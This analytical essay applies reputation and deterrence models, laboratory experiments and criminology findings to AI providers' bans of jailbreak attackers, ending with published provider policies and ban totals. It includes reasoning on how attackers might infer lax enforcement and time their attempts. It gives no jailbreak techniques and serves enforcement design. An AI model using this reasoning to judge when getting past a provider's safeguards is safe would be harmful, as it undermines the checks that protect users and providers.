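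Attackers could make the same mistake if they thought a truly strict provider would ban slightly more people than any provider actually can, and attributed the bans they saw to routine sweeps for payment fraud. But distinguishing 80 percent from 80.1 percent takes a very long record, so the result has little bearing on a service whose attackers have heard of a few dozen bans. Vong also shows that reputation survives if attackers can explain the record by some form of commitment, even an inaccurate one.

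### News about the provider

Attackers may learn about a provider from sources other than its bans. A former employee might describe how it handles flagged accounts, or a newspaper might report that it has dismissed half its investigators. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2025) adds such news to the chain-store model. After each round, everyone sees a signal about whether the incumbent is tough or normal, and the signal does not depend on what anyone did in that round.

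A longer series of attackers now gives the provider more reason to ban, because there are more future attacks to deter, but it also gives attackers more time to learn from the news that the provider is lenient. Dilmé and Kolb found that the outcome depends on the cost of a ban. Below a certain threshold, early attackers stay away if the series is long enough, even if they think the provider is very unlikely to be firm. Above it, the first attacker goes ahead if they initially think the provider is unlikely enough to be firm, however long the series is.

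Their formula gives a rough threshold for a provider that cares as much about the future as the present, facing attackers who gain half as much from an attack as they lose from a ban (b = 0.5). If the signals follow a bell curve and each one would let an observer guess the provider's type correctly about 60 percent of the time, the threshold is about seven times what the provider gains when one attacker stays away. If the signals allow correct guesses only 55 percent of the time, the threshold rises to about 26 times that gain.

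Most providers would probably be below either threshold, since a ban usually costs them little more than a review and the lost subscription. Bans on large business customers are the exception, because a provider might lose millions by cutting off a company whose users attempt jailbreaks. A few leaks about its reluctance to do so could ruin its reputation for strictness towards such companies.

Patience does not solve the problem, because the threshold stays finite even for a provider that values the future as much as the present. Attackers will eventually recognize a lenient provider from the news, so its reputation can deter only a limited number of attacks. If the news is very revealing, attackers behave almost as they would in a single round, and stay away only if they already think the provider is probably firm.

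### When the provider chooses its policy

Milgrom and Roberts suggested that an incumbent might fight because it had committed itself to fighting in advance. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, examined whether a rational incumbent would choose such a commitment. In their model, the incumbent has a small chance of being able to bind itself to a plan for every future entrant. Entrants learn about the plan but have a slight chance of misreading it. These two changes eliminate deterrence, so everyone enters and the incumbent never fights, as in Selten's original paradox.

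To see why, suppose a provider has bound itself to a plan that includes some bans, and consider the last attacker it plans to ban. This ban is worth including only if it keeps that attacker away, because everyone later will attack anyway. A lenient provider without a binding plan would tolerate this attacker, since it would have nobody left to deter. Until then, it would have acted just like the committed provider, so the attacker can't tell the two apart from their records. The attacker therefore still thinks the provider is probably lenient, and attacks. The ban would hurt the provider without deterring anyone, so the provider would leave it out of the plan. This contradicts the assumption that the plan includes bans, so a rational provider plans none.

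Publishing the plan does not help, even if attackers read it correctly 99 times out of 100. They have already worked out that a rational provider would plan no bans, so if they read a policy that promises some, they assume they have misread it.

Few attackers reason like this, and real policies do not cover a fixed list of people. Adolph and Wolfstetter also exclude plans that involve chance, such as banning two in three offenders, and they note that allowing these might restore some deterrence. Trockel had found that a response fixed in secret could deter when everyone knew that the incumbent decided in advance. Deterrence fails here because attackers think the provider probably decides case by case. So attackers have more reason to believe that a provider will be firm if it did not choose firmness in order to deter them, for example if a law required bans.

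### Why fear fades after a ban

The learning example does not explain why attackers might become bolder after a period with no attempts. Yet police crackdowns often reduce crime for a while after they end, and then the effect wears off. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) explains this pattern by the cost of starting an investigation. In its model, a regulator decides in each period whether to inspect, and a new firm decides whether to break the rules. The public sees only convictions. Inspecting costs a little in every period, and resuming after a pause costs extra.

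For an AI provider, starting an investigation might take extra work because staff have to move onto jailbreak campaigns and learn the latest techniques. Attackers learn from a public ban that investigators were recently at work. The investigators are probably still there, because if they stopped they would have to repeat the start-up work later, so fewer people attack. As time passes without another ban, attackers increasingly suspect that the investigators have moved on. Attacks gradually return to their normal level and stay there until the next ban.

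The normal level has to be just high enough to make an investigation worth starting. Let c be the cost of investigating for one period, S the start-up cost, y the value of a ban to the investigators, and δ the weight they give to the next period relative to this one. The share of potential attackers who attack is then

(c + (1 − δ)S) / (y − δS)

If c is 0.1, S is 2, y is 5 and δ is 0.9, about 9 percent attack in normal times. If the start-up cost S falls to 1, only about 5 percent do. A lower start-up cost also shortens the quiet period after a ban, because the provider has less reason to keep investigating while few people attack. Dilmé and Garrett show that when inspections are frequent, the drop in attacks in normal times outweighs the effect of the shorter quiet period, so offending falls on average. A long quiet period after a ban may therefore indicate a slow enforcement team rather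 than an effective one.

Fear may also fade for other reasons, such as people giving too much weight to recent events. Dilmé and Garrett point out a way to tell these explanations apart. If only attackers' perceptions change after a ban, further bans should become rarer, because fewer people are attacking and the provider is no more alert. If the provider really is more alert, bans may become more common even though attacks have fallen. They cite a six-month crackdown in the Georgetown area of Washington, in which arrests and fines rose sharply while reported robberies fell modestly. A provider that logged both attempts and bans could run the same check.

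The investigators in the basic model value convictions in themselves, as they might if their employer judged them by the number of accounts they closed. Dilmé and Garrett also consider a regulator that cares only about preventing offences. The same cycle can still occur, but so can a permanent "crime wave". If attackers expect no further bans after seeing one, that ban does not deter them, so the provider has no reason to investigate and the attackers' expectation is confirmed.

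### Announced and vague enforcement

A provider benefits from being vague about its enforcement if attackers overestimate the risk of a ban. Suppose it bans 20 percent of attempts, attackers guess 50 percent, and most of them would attack only if the chance were below 30 percent. Most stay away, so they don't discover their mistake. But a few who accept more risk may attack anyway and post their results. If they report one ban in five attempts, readers who started from the uniform prior estimate the risk at 2/7, or about 29 percent, which is low enough for the cautious majority to attack too.

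Vagueness hurts a provider that is stricter than attackers think, so it will want to prove how strict it is if it can, for example by publishing audited figures. Attackers will then suspect that silent providers are lax. Suppose many providers have ban rates spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Attackers who know nothing else assume a rate of 50 percent, so every provider above 50 publishes its rate. Attackers then assume that the silent ones average 25 percent, so those above 25 publish too, and so on until only the laxest stay silent. Without proof, this process never starts, because any provider can claim to be strict.

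The best choice also depends on how badly people want to attack. Suppose a provider runs two services and has enough staff to ban 30 percent of attempts on each, or 60 percent on one and none on the other. If attackers hold back only when the risk exceeds 50 percent, spreading the staff deters nobody, while announcing that they will all work on one service protects that service. If attackers hold back when the risk exceeds 20 percent, spreading the staff protects both services, while the announced policy leaves one unprotected. Some attackers who avoid the guarded service may also move to the other one. Dilmé and Garrett note that several earlier studies also found that the value of announced targeting depends on people's preferences for offending.

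Warnings show people how close they are to a ban. *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships* describes a general advantage of withholding such feedback, which is that people may be easier to motivate when they do not know how they are doing. Suppose a provider notices half of all attempts and bans an account the second time it notices one. If it sends a warning the first time, an attacker can try without risk until the warning arrives, which takes two attempts on average, and the next attempt carries a 50 percent risk of a ban. If the provider sends no warning, the second attempt carries a 25 percent risk. An attacker who accepts risks of up to 20 percent would then stop after one attempt, instead of an average of two with warnings.

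Determined attackers make more attempts when the service doesn't warn them. Someone who accepts risks of up to 38 percent would stop after a warning. Without one, the risk is 25 percent on the second attempt, 33 percent on the third and 37.5 percent on the fourth, so this person makes up to four attempts, or 3.25 on average after accounting for bans. Warnings therefore work better against determined attackers than against timid ones, provided the attackers still have something to lose. Warnings also give honest users who set off a filter by accident a chance to change what they are doing.

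A provider might also announce when it is investigating. Dilmé and Garrett found that if investigations are frequent, publishing them leads to more offending in the long run than publishing convictions alone. With the same figures as before, 2 percent of potential attackers attack just after a period when they know the provider was investigating, and 42 percent attack just after a period when they know it was not. When attackers can see an investigation begin, they stop immediately, so investigators catch few of them, and starting an investigation is worthwhile only if attacks are very common. If investigations are less frequent, publishing them can either raise or lower offending. On this account, a provider has more to gain from publicising bans than from publicising when it investigates.

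### Concentrating on a few attackers

When a provider has too few staff to ban every offender, its choice of whom to ban first can matter more than the total number of bans. In *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), Kleiman and Kilmer argue that concentrating scarce punishment can shift a group from most people offending to few offending.

Suppose ten people attack a service every week, the provider can ban three attackers a week, and each person would stop if the chance of a ban exceeded 50 percent. While all ten attack, each faces a 30 percent chance, so they all continue. If only five attacked, each would face a 60 percent chance, and they would all stop. With the same capacity for bans, the provider could therefore face constant attacks or almost none, depending on how many people are attacking at the start.

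To get from one state to the other, the provider could temporarily double its capacity, or it could tell three of the attackers that it will act against them first. Those three face a certain ban if they continue, so they stop. Because the provider has used none of its capacity, it can then give the next three the same warning. After four rounds of warnings all ten have stopped, and in this ideal case the provider has banned nobody. The Niskanen Center's *Certainty as a foundation for justice* makes a similar case for certainty in criminal justice. It contrasts certainty with what Kleiman called "random draconianism", harsh punishment for whoever happens to get caught, and argues that deterring most people leaves resources for the few who persist.

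The method fails if the first three people ignore the warning and return every week under new names, because they use up the provider's whole capacity and the other seven can attack without risk. So the provider must be able to recognise the people it has warned, or at least make it hard for them to start again.

### New names and newcomers

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick studied communities whose members can discard a bad reputation by taking a new name. Such a community cannot treat a known offender worse than a newcomer, because the offender would return as a newcomer. If it wants bad behaviour to have consequences, it has to treat all newcomers badly. Friedman and Resnick call this paying one's dues, and show that in a large community where people sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement produces much more cooperation.

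For bans, the dues are part of L. If a provider gives every new account limited access for its first month, someone who loses an established account loses at least a month of full access. But honest newcomers have to wait too. If ten in every thousand new users are attackers, the limit also applies to the 990 who aren't.

Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. The first is an entry fee, which also raises the cost of starting again and lets the community trust newcomers immediately, but keeps out people who cannot afford it or would gain little from joining. The second is to give each person a single free pseudonym that they cannot replace. An intermediary would check that nobody received two, and encryption would prevent anyone from connecting the pseudonym to the person's real identity. A banned person could then not return under a new pseudonym, even though the provider would not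 know who they were.

None of these measures makes an established account trustworthy forever. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) warned that online sellers could quickly build a good reputation in order to exploit it. Similarly, an attacker with an established account will still risk it for an attack they value more.

### When looking good makes enforcement worse

So far, the provider has wanted attackers to think it strict, but its customers may worry that it bans people too readily. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows how a concern for reputation can be self-defeating in such a situation. In the model, as Wolitzky presents it, a mechanic sees a series of motorists whose cars are equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a dishonest one always replaces the engine. Motorists can see which repairs the mechanic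 has done but not which ones the cars needed.

Suppose motorists would stop coming after 100 engine replacements in a row. An honest mechanic who has done 99 will then give the next car a tune-up even if it needs an engine, to prove they are honest. Motorists can predict this, so they stop coming after 99. The mechanic then avoids the ninety-ninth replacement, so motorists stop coming after 98, and so on. In the simplest version, in which motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest, a sufficiently patient mechanic never gets any work. If the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist and the wrong one is worth -2, this happens once the mechanic values the next visit at more than 75 percent of the current one.

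A provider might be in the mechanic's position with companies that are deciding whether to build products on its models. These companies can see that it has banned accounts but usually not whether the account holders deserved it. A careful provider that has recently banned many people could leave a genuine attacker alone to show that it does not ban people too readily. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, attackers are most afraid just after a ban, but if the provider cares enough about reassuring these companies, it could be least willing to impose another ban after a run of them. A provider that mainly wants to impress a strict regulator has the opposite incentive, to ban people it believes are innocent.

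According to Wolitzky, later work by Ely, Fudenberg and Levine found that adding a small chance of a mechanic who always does the right repair solves the problem only if such mechanics are far more likely than dishonest ones. But Ely and Välimäki found that the losses can be avoided when everyone has long-run objectives. A company with a long contract, for example, might accept a few doubtful bans because it would benefit later from what it learned about the provider.

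## Experiments and surveys on uncertain punishment

Economists have tested reputation models by paying volunteers to play the games they describe, and criminologists have studied how offenders respond to warnings and arrests. None of these studies involved AI accounts, but they show how closely people's behavior matches the models' assumptions when they are unsure about punishment.

### A lending game

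*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) tested Kreps and Wilson's theory with loans instead of price wars. One borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender sees how the borrower treated the earlier ones and decides whether to lend. A normal borrower gains most by defaulting, while an honest one prefers to repay. Borrowers know their own type, but lenders know only how common each type is. *Behavioural Game Theory* (Camerer, Ho and Chong) lists the payoffs.

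| What happens | Lender gets | Normal borrower gets | Honest borrower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender refuses | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Borrower repays | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Borrower defaults | −100 | 150 | 0 |

A normal borrower is in much the same position as a lenient provider. Repaying costs the borrower 90 now but encourages the next lender to lend, just as a ban that leaves the provider worse off now may discourage the next attacker.

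In some sessions a third of the borrowers were honest. A lender who expects repayment with a probability of 11/14, or about 79 percent, does equally well by lending or refusing. With b replaced by 11/14, the chain-store formulas predict that a normal borrower in these sessions should repay the first three loans and then start to default some of the time.

After many repetitions of the eight-round game, the players came close to this prediction. Lenders usually lent in the early rounds and rarely in the last two, while normal borrowers rarely defaulted early and usually defaulted at the end. But borrowers kept repaying for longer, and more often, than the theory predicts. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this by supposing that lenders expected about 17 percent of normal borrowers to act honestly anyway. They called this belief a "homemade" prior, because the players brought it with them to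 the experiment. Adding it raises the lenders' initial belief that a borrower is honest from 33 to about 45 percent, which is enough to make a normal borrower repay the fourth loan as well.

Camerer and Weigelt estimated roughly the same 17 percent in sessions where no borrower was honest and the lenders had never heard of honest types. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, reanalysed the data and found that the standard theory described these sessions no better than assuming every move was a coin toss. With homemade priors added, the estimated share of random moves fell to 48 percent in the first third of the games and 19 percent in the last third. But the size of the adjustments Schmidt needed varied between experimental designs, so the 17 percent figure should not be assumed to hold in other settings.

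Attackers probably bring beliefs to an AI service too, so a new provider may start with some unearned reputation for firmness. The strength of that reputation is hard to guess from these experiments, because most people have met borrowers who repay out of honesty but few have watched a company ban customers at a loss.

Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, ran a harder test of the theory. They shortened the game to six rounds and had each borrower face the same lender throughout. With Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs, they got similar results. They then reduced what a normal borrower earned by defaulting.

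The theory oddly predicts that lenders will lend less when borrowers have less to gain by defaulting. Late in the game, lenders are supposed to lend just often enough to leave a normal borrower indifferent between repaying and defaulting. With two rounds left, this requires a 64 percent chance of a final loan if a default is worth 150, but only a 44 percent chance if it is worth 100. Borrowers should default at the same rate in both cases, because that rate depends only on the lenders' payoffs.

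Contrary to both predictions, borrowers changed their behaviour and lenders did not lend less. Homemade priors could not explain the discrepancy. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online index of repeated studies, lists Neral and Ochs's experiment as a failed replication of Kreps and Wilson, although Kreps and Wilson's paper is theoretical and had no data to replicate. The atlas lists no attempt to repeat Neral and Ochs's experiment.

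The ban model makes the same odd prediction. Late in the series, attackers stay away with probability 1/a, where a is the provider's gain from deterring one of them, so a provider with more to gain from deterrence should face more attacks. Neral and Ochs's results are a reason to distrust such predictions. The broader prediction, that people protect a reputation early and give it up near the end, has held up much better.

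### The chain-store game in the laboratory

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the chain-store game with one monopolist facing eight entrants in turn. Weak monopolists, who would do better in any single round by sharing the market, often fought all the early entrants, even when the experiment included no strong monopolists, who prefer to fight. Selten's backward induction therefore failed to predict how people played, as Selten had expected. But the data also contradicted several of Kreps and Wilson's detailed predictions.

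*The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) used the same payoffs to examine whether the length of the series matters. A weak defender got 300 points if an entrant stayed out, 160 for giving way to one that came in and 70 for fighting it. Entrants knew that a third of the defenders were strong. Volunteers at Princeton University played against either four or eight entrants, played the whole series four times, and earned between $18 and $30.

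| Situation | Theory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First of eight entrants | Never enters | Large majority entered |
| First of four entrants | Enters about 36 percent of the time | More than 80 percent entered |
| Weak defender against first of eight | Always fights | Most gave way |
| Weak defender near the end | Gives way more and more often | Most kept fighting until the second-to-last round |

Deterrence emerged later than the theory predicts. Entry fell in the second and third rounds, then stayed low against defenders who had never given way. Entrants were significantly more likely to challenge a defender who had given way. The number of entrants made little difference, and weak defenders facing eight entrants were 24 percentage points less likely to fight the first one than those facing four. The theory predicts the opposite, because a reputation for fighting can deter more entrants in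 a longer series.

In a separate one-round version, weak defenders fought only 8 percent of the time, so few of them seem to have enjoyed fighting for its own sake. By the fourth repetition of the longer games, more weak defenders had learned to fight early, although about half of those facing eight entrants still gave way to the first. Some who gave way explained afterwards that 160 points were better than 70, and apparently did not consider what later entrants would do. Other weak defenders fought until the last round and then gave way because, as one put it, "no one's going to see the results of your action".

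The early entrants hardly changed their behaviour with experience. Tingley and Walter suggest that they may have expected some defenders to give way, as some did. Some entrants may also have thought the game unfair, because an entrant who stayed out got 95 points while the defender got 300. Entering narrowed that gap whatever the defender did.

If attackers behave similarly, the provider of a new AI service should expect a wave of early attempts, even if a well-informed attacker would have reason to stay away. The provider's response to that wave would then matter more than the theory suggests, because in the theory the threat alone deters early attackers. The analogy is weaker for providers, because a company can plan its enforcement over years and is less likely to overlook the future than a student in an hour-long session. Unlike the volunteers, attackers on an AI service also can't see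 every earlier response and don't know when the series will end.

A provider may face one persistent attacker or many separate ones. In Kreps and Wilson's basic model, this makes no difference. *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* describes laboratory games, including the chain-store game, in which a single long-term opponent challenged the reputation builder significantly more often than a series of one-time opponents did. The paper attributes this to reputation builders being more predictable than the theory requires, which makes it valuable to learn how one of them responds. A long-term opponent can use that information itself instead of leaving it to the strangers who play next.

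By this reasoning, someone who expects to hold several accounts has more reason to test a provider than someone who wants one answer from a model. People who share results on a forum fall in between. They may value the group's success or their standing in it, and players in these games could earn neither.

The volunteers also took threats more seriously than standard theory predicts. In Tingley and Walter's *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (2011), defenders could send entrants a free, non-binding threat. These threats deterred entrants in the early rounds, when deterrence was otherwise weakest, and defenders who had made a threat became more eager to fight. A published ban policy might have some of the same effect on a new service. But entrants received the threat directly from their opponent, while attackers may never read the terms of service. The effect could also fade once attackers have seen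 enough threats go unenforced.

### Warnings to computer intruders

Laboratory volunteers are not trying to do anything illegal, so Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) studied real intruders in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner*. They set up computers solely for intruders to break into. Only some of the computers displayed a warning once an intruder got in. They ran the experiment twice and recorded 3,768 intrusions in the second run alone.

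The warning made intrusions significantly shorter, but it did not make intruders leave immediately or make intrusions less frequent. It shortened repeated intrusions less on computers with a fast internet connection. This fits the decision rule, because a fast connection makes a hijacked computer more useful, and it takes a larger expected loss to outweigh a larger gain.

Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that offenders continue but do less, or take more care, to reduce the risk of punishment. A shorter visit could mean that the intruder did less harm or that they did the same things faster. Time spent on a system is a poor measure of harm if someone can copy a valuable file in seconds. *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa et al., 2017) describes the earlier work as focused on passive attempts to avoid detection, and instead examines what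 intruders do on a computer after seeing a threat.

If an AI provider warned its users and the number of flagged attempts then fell, it would face the same ambiguity. It would need to check what users obtained from the model as well as how many attempts it flagged.

A warning from an AI provider could also be a stronger threat than the banner. An intruder on a stranger's computer has no account there to lose and may doubt that anyone could find them, while a user with a paid account knows that the company can close it. On the other hand, the banner suggested that intruders might face legal trouble, and most jailbreak attempts risk only the account. Automated programs, which warnings don't affect, may also have carried out some of the intrusions. If so, the experiment understates the banner's effect on people who read it.

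### Warnings on a decoy website

Warnings seem to work better on people who have not yet started. For *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and Krone (2022) created a fake website that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. When 528 men aged 18 to 32 tried to visit the site, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group went straight to the landing page. The second first saw a text warning that it is illegal to share sexual images of people who appear to be under 18, and the third first saw the same warning with an animation.

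On the landing page, 60 percent of the men who had seen no warning tried to enter the site, compared with 43 percent of those who saw the text warning and 38 percent of those who saw the animation. If the groups were equal in size, each had 176 men, and the text warning deterred about 30. The 17-point gap between no warning and the text warning would then be more than three times its standard error, the usual measure of how much a result varies by chance. The five-point gap between text and animation would be only about one standard error, so there is little evidence that the animation deterred more men than the text did.

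CrimeSolutions, a US government site that evaluates crime-prevention programmes, rates such messages as effective based on more than one study. One of these, *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021), was an earlier trial that divided 419 people seeking a decoy site for "barely legal" pornography into five groups.

Unlike the intruders, some of these men stopped, at least on this site. The trial could not establish whether they then looked for a similar site without a warning, which would be displacement. Because the warning stated the law, the trial also could not establish whether men left out of fear, or because they had not known the law or did not want to do anything wrong.

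The closest parallel on an AI service is a user who sees a notice, after a first jailbreak attempt, that such attempts can lead to a ban. If the results carried over exactly, the notice would stop more than a quarter of the people who would otherwise have continued. People who try repeatedly are harder to deter, because they have already seen the model refuse and kept going. Jailbreakers also see what they do differently from people who share these images. Many men would be ashamed if others found out they had visited such a site, while some jailbreakers publish their successes.

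### How much an arrest changes expectations

The learning formula assumes that people revise their estimate of the risk after each experience. Anwar and Loughran (2011) tested this assumption with young offenders in *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*. Their research drew on the Pathways to Desistance study, which, according to a U.S. Department of Justice bulletin, followed adolescents at several sites over time, most of them convicted of serious crimes.

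Anwar and Loughran found that someone who committed one crime and was arrested raised their estimate of the chance of getting caught by 6.3 percent, compared with someone who was not arrested. Under the learning formula, a complete beginner banned on the first attempt would have an estimate 33 percentage points higher than one who was not banned. Even if the 6.3 percent means percentage points, the formula gives a gap that small only after about 14 attempts. Either these offenders already had a lot of experience, or they gave each new experience less weight than the formula does.

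The data partly support the first explanation. Anwar and Loughran found that offenders lowered their estimates after crimes that went unpunished, and that very experienced offenders eventually stopped revising them. An arrest also seemed to change mainly the perceived risk of the same type of crime, so an arrest for theft, for instance, did little to make violence seem riskier.

For AI services, this suggests that a ban most changes how risky jailbreaking seems to people who have rarely tried it. Someone on their tenth account may have stopped learning from bans. A ban for trying to write malware may also do little to change how risky someone thinks other misuse is, particularly if the provider doesn't explain the ban. The explanation matters more here than in criminal justice, where an arrested person normally hears what the police suspect them of.

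The figure is an average. Thomas, Loughran and Piquero extended the model in *Do individual characteristics explain variation in sanction risk updating* because earlier research had found that punishment affects some people more than others. Raising someone's estimate of the risk also may not deter them. Under the decision rule, someone who needs an estimate above 60 percent to stop will not change their behaviour when it rises from 30 to 36 percent.

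### Certainty, severity and ambiguity

Research on crime does not support the decision rule's implication that doubling the chance of a ban has the same effect as doubling the attacker's loss from a ban. According to Nagin's 2013 review, studies of increased police presence consistently find that it deters crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect.

That finding may not hold for bans. Raising a prison sentence from 15 years to 20 adds punishment that the offender will not feel for 15 years, and people tend to give little weight to anything so distant, whereas a banned user loses the account immediately. That loss may also be so small that increasing it is the only way to deter anyone, as with the attacker in the earlier example who stood to lose only $20. Nagin names the effect of shorter prison sentences as a priority for future research, so there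 is the least evidence about the punishments that most resemble bans.

In this research, "certainty" mostly means the actual chance of punishment or a person's best guess at it. Attackers on AI services also face ambiguity, meaning they do not know the odds. This matters because people may react differently to a known 30 percent chance of punishment than to a chance that could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, even though the midpoint is the same.

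The attacker from the decision rule has $30 to gain, faces an expected loss of $80 × e, and stops if e is above 0.375. This attacker goes ahead if told that the provider bans 30 percent of detected offenders. A cautious attacker told only that the figure is between 10 and 50 percent might plan for 50 percent, expect to lose $40, and stop, in which case ambiguity would help the provider. But if the range were 30 to 70 percent, an optimistic attacker might plan for 30 percent and go ahead, although an exact figure of 50 percent would have stopped them. Whether ambiguity deters therefore depends on how high the risk is and on whether the attacker is cautious or optimistic.

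None of the experiments above tests this directly, which would require keeping the actual chance of punishment the same for everyone and varying only how precisely people know it. The reputation games come closest when they leave out the strong or honest types without telling the other players what to expect. In those versions, Camerer and Weigelt's lenders acted as if 17 percent of borrowers were honest, and Jung and colleagues' weak monopolists still fought early entrants. People who do not know the odds therefore allow for the chance that others will act against their short-term interest.

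In the chain-store model, a chance well below 17 percent that the defender is strong is enough to deter most attackers. In Tingley and Walter's games that chance was a third, yet most of the first entrants attacked. They seem to have doubted that a weak defender would bluff, and most of the weak defenders they met did not.

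## What providers threaten and what attackers can see

An attacker who has never been banned has to judge the risk of a ban without inside information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules against jailbreaking and describe the penalties, but they reveal much less about how often jailbreakers lose their accounts.

### Rules and penalties

All three companies treat bypassing safeguards as an offence in itself. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits interfering with its guardrails without permission, including by jailbreaking. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing", so even a well-meaning researcher who probes ChatGPT uninvited breaks the rules. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits manipulating a model to bypass its safety filters, though Google may make exceptions for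 educational or scientific reasons, among others.

A failed jailbreak attempt can also count against a user. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists attempts to get around safety filters as a reason for a warning. But a refusal alone is weak evidence of a violation, because filters also stop harmless requests. Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not by itself mean they broke the rules.

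Refusal is normally the first response. The companies describe these further steps:

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | For certain violations | When it believes prompts break its policy | When it confirms a violation |
| Restriction | Possible if violations continue | Slower or limited access | Temporary limits for developers |
| Suspension | Possible for any breach | Possible for any breach | Temporary, for developers |
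| Ban | May extend to the user's other accounts | Forbids the user to return on another account | A last resort for developers, and may extend to other Google services |
| Police | If there is an imminent and credible risk to others | At its own discretion | Not mentioned on its enforcement pages |

Few jailbreak attempts would meet OpenAI's standard for calling the police, so most attackers risk losing only their access. Google warns in its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account. In the earlier example, a ban had to cost the attacker more than $75 before beliefs about enforcement made any difference. Someone with years of email in a Google account might pay far more than that to keep it. But in *Abuse monitoring*, which covers developers, Google reserves permanent closure for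 serious violations, so an attacker may doubt that a few jailbreak attempts would lead to it.

The companies do not have to follow these steps in order. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow it to suspend or terminate access "at any time without notice" if it believes a user has broken the terms. Under its *Terms of Use* (2026), OpenAI promises notice before it closes an inactive account, but not before it bans someone for a violation. Under its *Europe Terms of Use*, it also makes reasonable efforts to give notice before a ban so that users can save their data. One exception is when OpenAI reasonably believes that continued access would cause damage, which could easily apply to a serial jailbreaker. Google notifies users of confirmed violations. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reads Google's general terms as requiring advance notice when circumstances permit.

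Because providers need not warn users before penalizing them, an attacker who has had no warning can't assume the next attempt is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic also state that failing to enforce a term does not waive their right to enforce it later. Tolerating one attack therefore leaves a provider's contractual rights intact, although in the chain-store model the provider would lose its reputation. But attackers care about what a provider will do, and nearly every penalty is one that the provider "may" impose. OpenAI's firmest commitment is its zero-tolerance policy on violence. An attacker can learn little from the rules on jailbreaking except that the chance of a ban after detection (e) is above zero.

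### Anthropic's ban totals

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts between July and December 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 between January and June 2025, and 1.45 million between July and December 2025. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026).

That is about 63,000 bans a day. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take more than 1,300 people working eight hours every day, so software presumably makes most of the decisions. Attackers therefore have some reason to suspect that software closes accounts regardless of the downsides, and Milgrom and Roberts showed how strongly such a suspicion can deter. But software is best at catching offences that are easy to recognise. It can check where somebody signed up more reliably than it can distinguish a gradual jailbreak attempt from a novelist's research.

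Anthropic's totals combine breaches of the usage policy, which covers everything from spam to weapons, with breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on where people may use Claude. *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, for example, lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. Anthropic does not break the totals down by offence, so they do not show how many bans were for jailbreaking. They also count accounts rather than people, so someone who loses ten accounts is counted ten times.

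A large change in jailbreaking could therefore barely affect the total number of bans. If 50,000 of the bans in late 2025 were for jailbreak attempts, and fear of bans then halved that number, the 2026 total would be about 0.2 percent lower. The fall in early 2025 does not show that bans had begun to deter anyone, since Anthropic may have detected less or faced fewer bulk registrations. The total also depends on the number of users, because eight times as many users would produce eight times as many bans at the same rate.

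Anthropic's ban figures from before and after January 2026 may not be comparable. In its two 2025 updates, Anthropic described its enforcement as a response to violations of the usage policy. Since January 2026, the description has also mentioned the terms of service and the regional rules. Anthropic may have only clarified the wording, or it may have started counting bans it previously left out.

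### What outsiders can infer

To estimate e, an attacker would need to know how many offenders the provider detected as well as how many it banned. Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 would cover 95 percent of the offending accounts it detected if there were 12 million, but only 11 percent if there were 100 million. For jailbreakers alone, the attacker knows neither number. Fudenberg and Levine's reputation result requires a record that looks different when the provider is firm, but Anthropic's ban totals would look much the same whether it banned every jailbreaker it detected or none.

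Threat reports give more detail about fewer cases. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, all of which the company disrupted. This doesn't show that Anthropic always acts, because the report would omit any operation it missed or tolerated. The news can also be nine months old by publication. Although a hobbyist who wants a rude poem learns almost nothing from the report, someone planning a serious operation learns that Anthropic investigates such cases and sometimes shares its findings with the authorities.

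Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, in these cases. This is weak evidence of deterrence, because Anthropic attributes it to safeguards that make the models much less useful for harmful hacking, which lowers the attacker's gain (g). Fable had also been publicly available only since June, and some misuse may have gone undetected.

Even a banned user may not learn much about enforcement. In *None-US Claude users*, Amir6 described on a technology forum an email from Anthropic that cited "suspicious signals" of a breach of its rules on supported countries. If the account is accurate, the email gave the general charge without the evidence. Withholding the evidence protects the provider's detection methods, but it leaves guilty users unsure what gave them away and innocent users without a clear idea of what to change.

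Other users hear about bans mainly through unverified forum posts. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a user at an agricultural technology company reported that about 70 colleagues had lost access at once, including administrators who had received no warning. Readers who believe the story learn that Anthropic will suspend a paying business, but not whether it bans jailbreakers, because the writer did not know the reason for the suspension.

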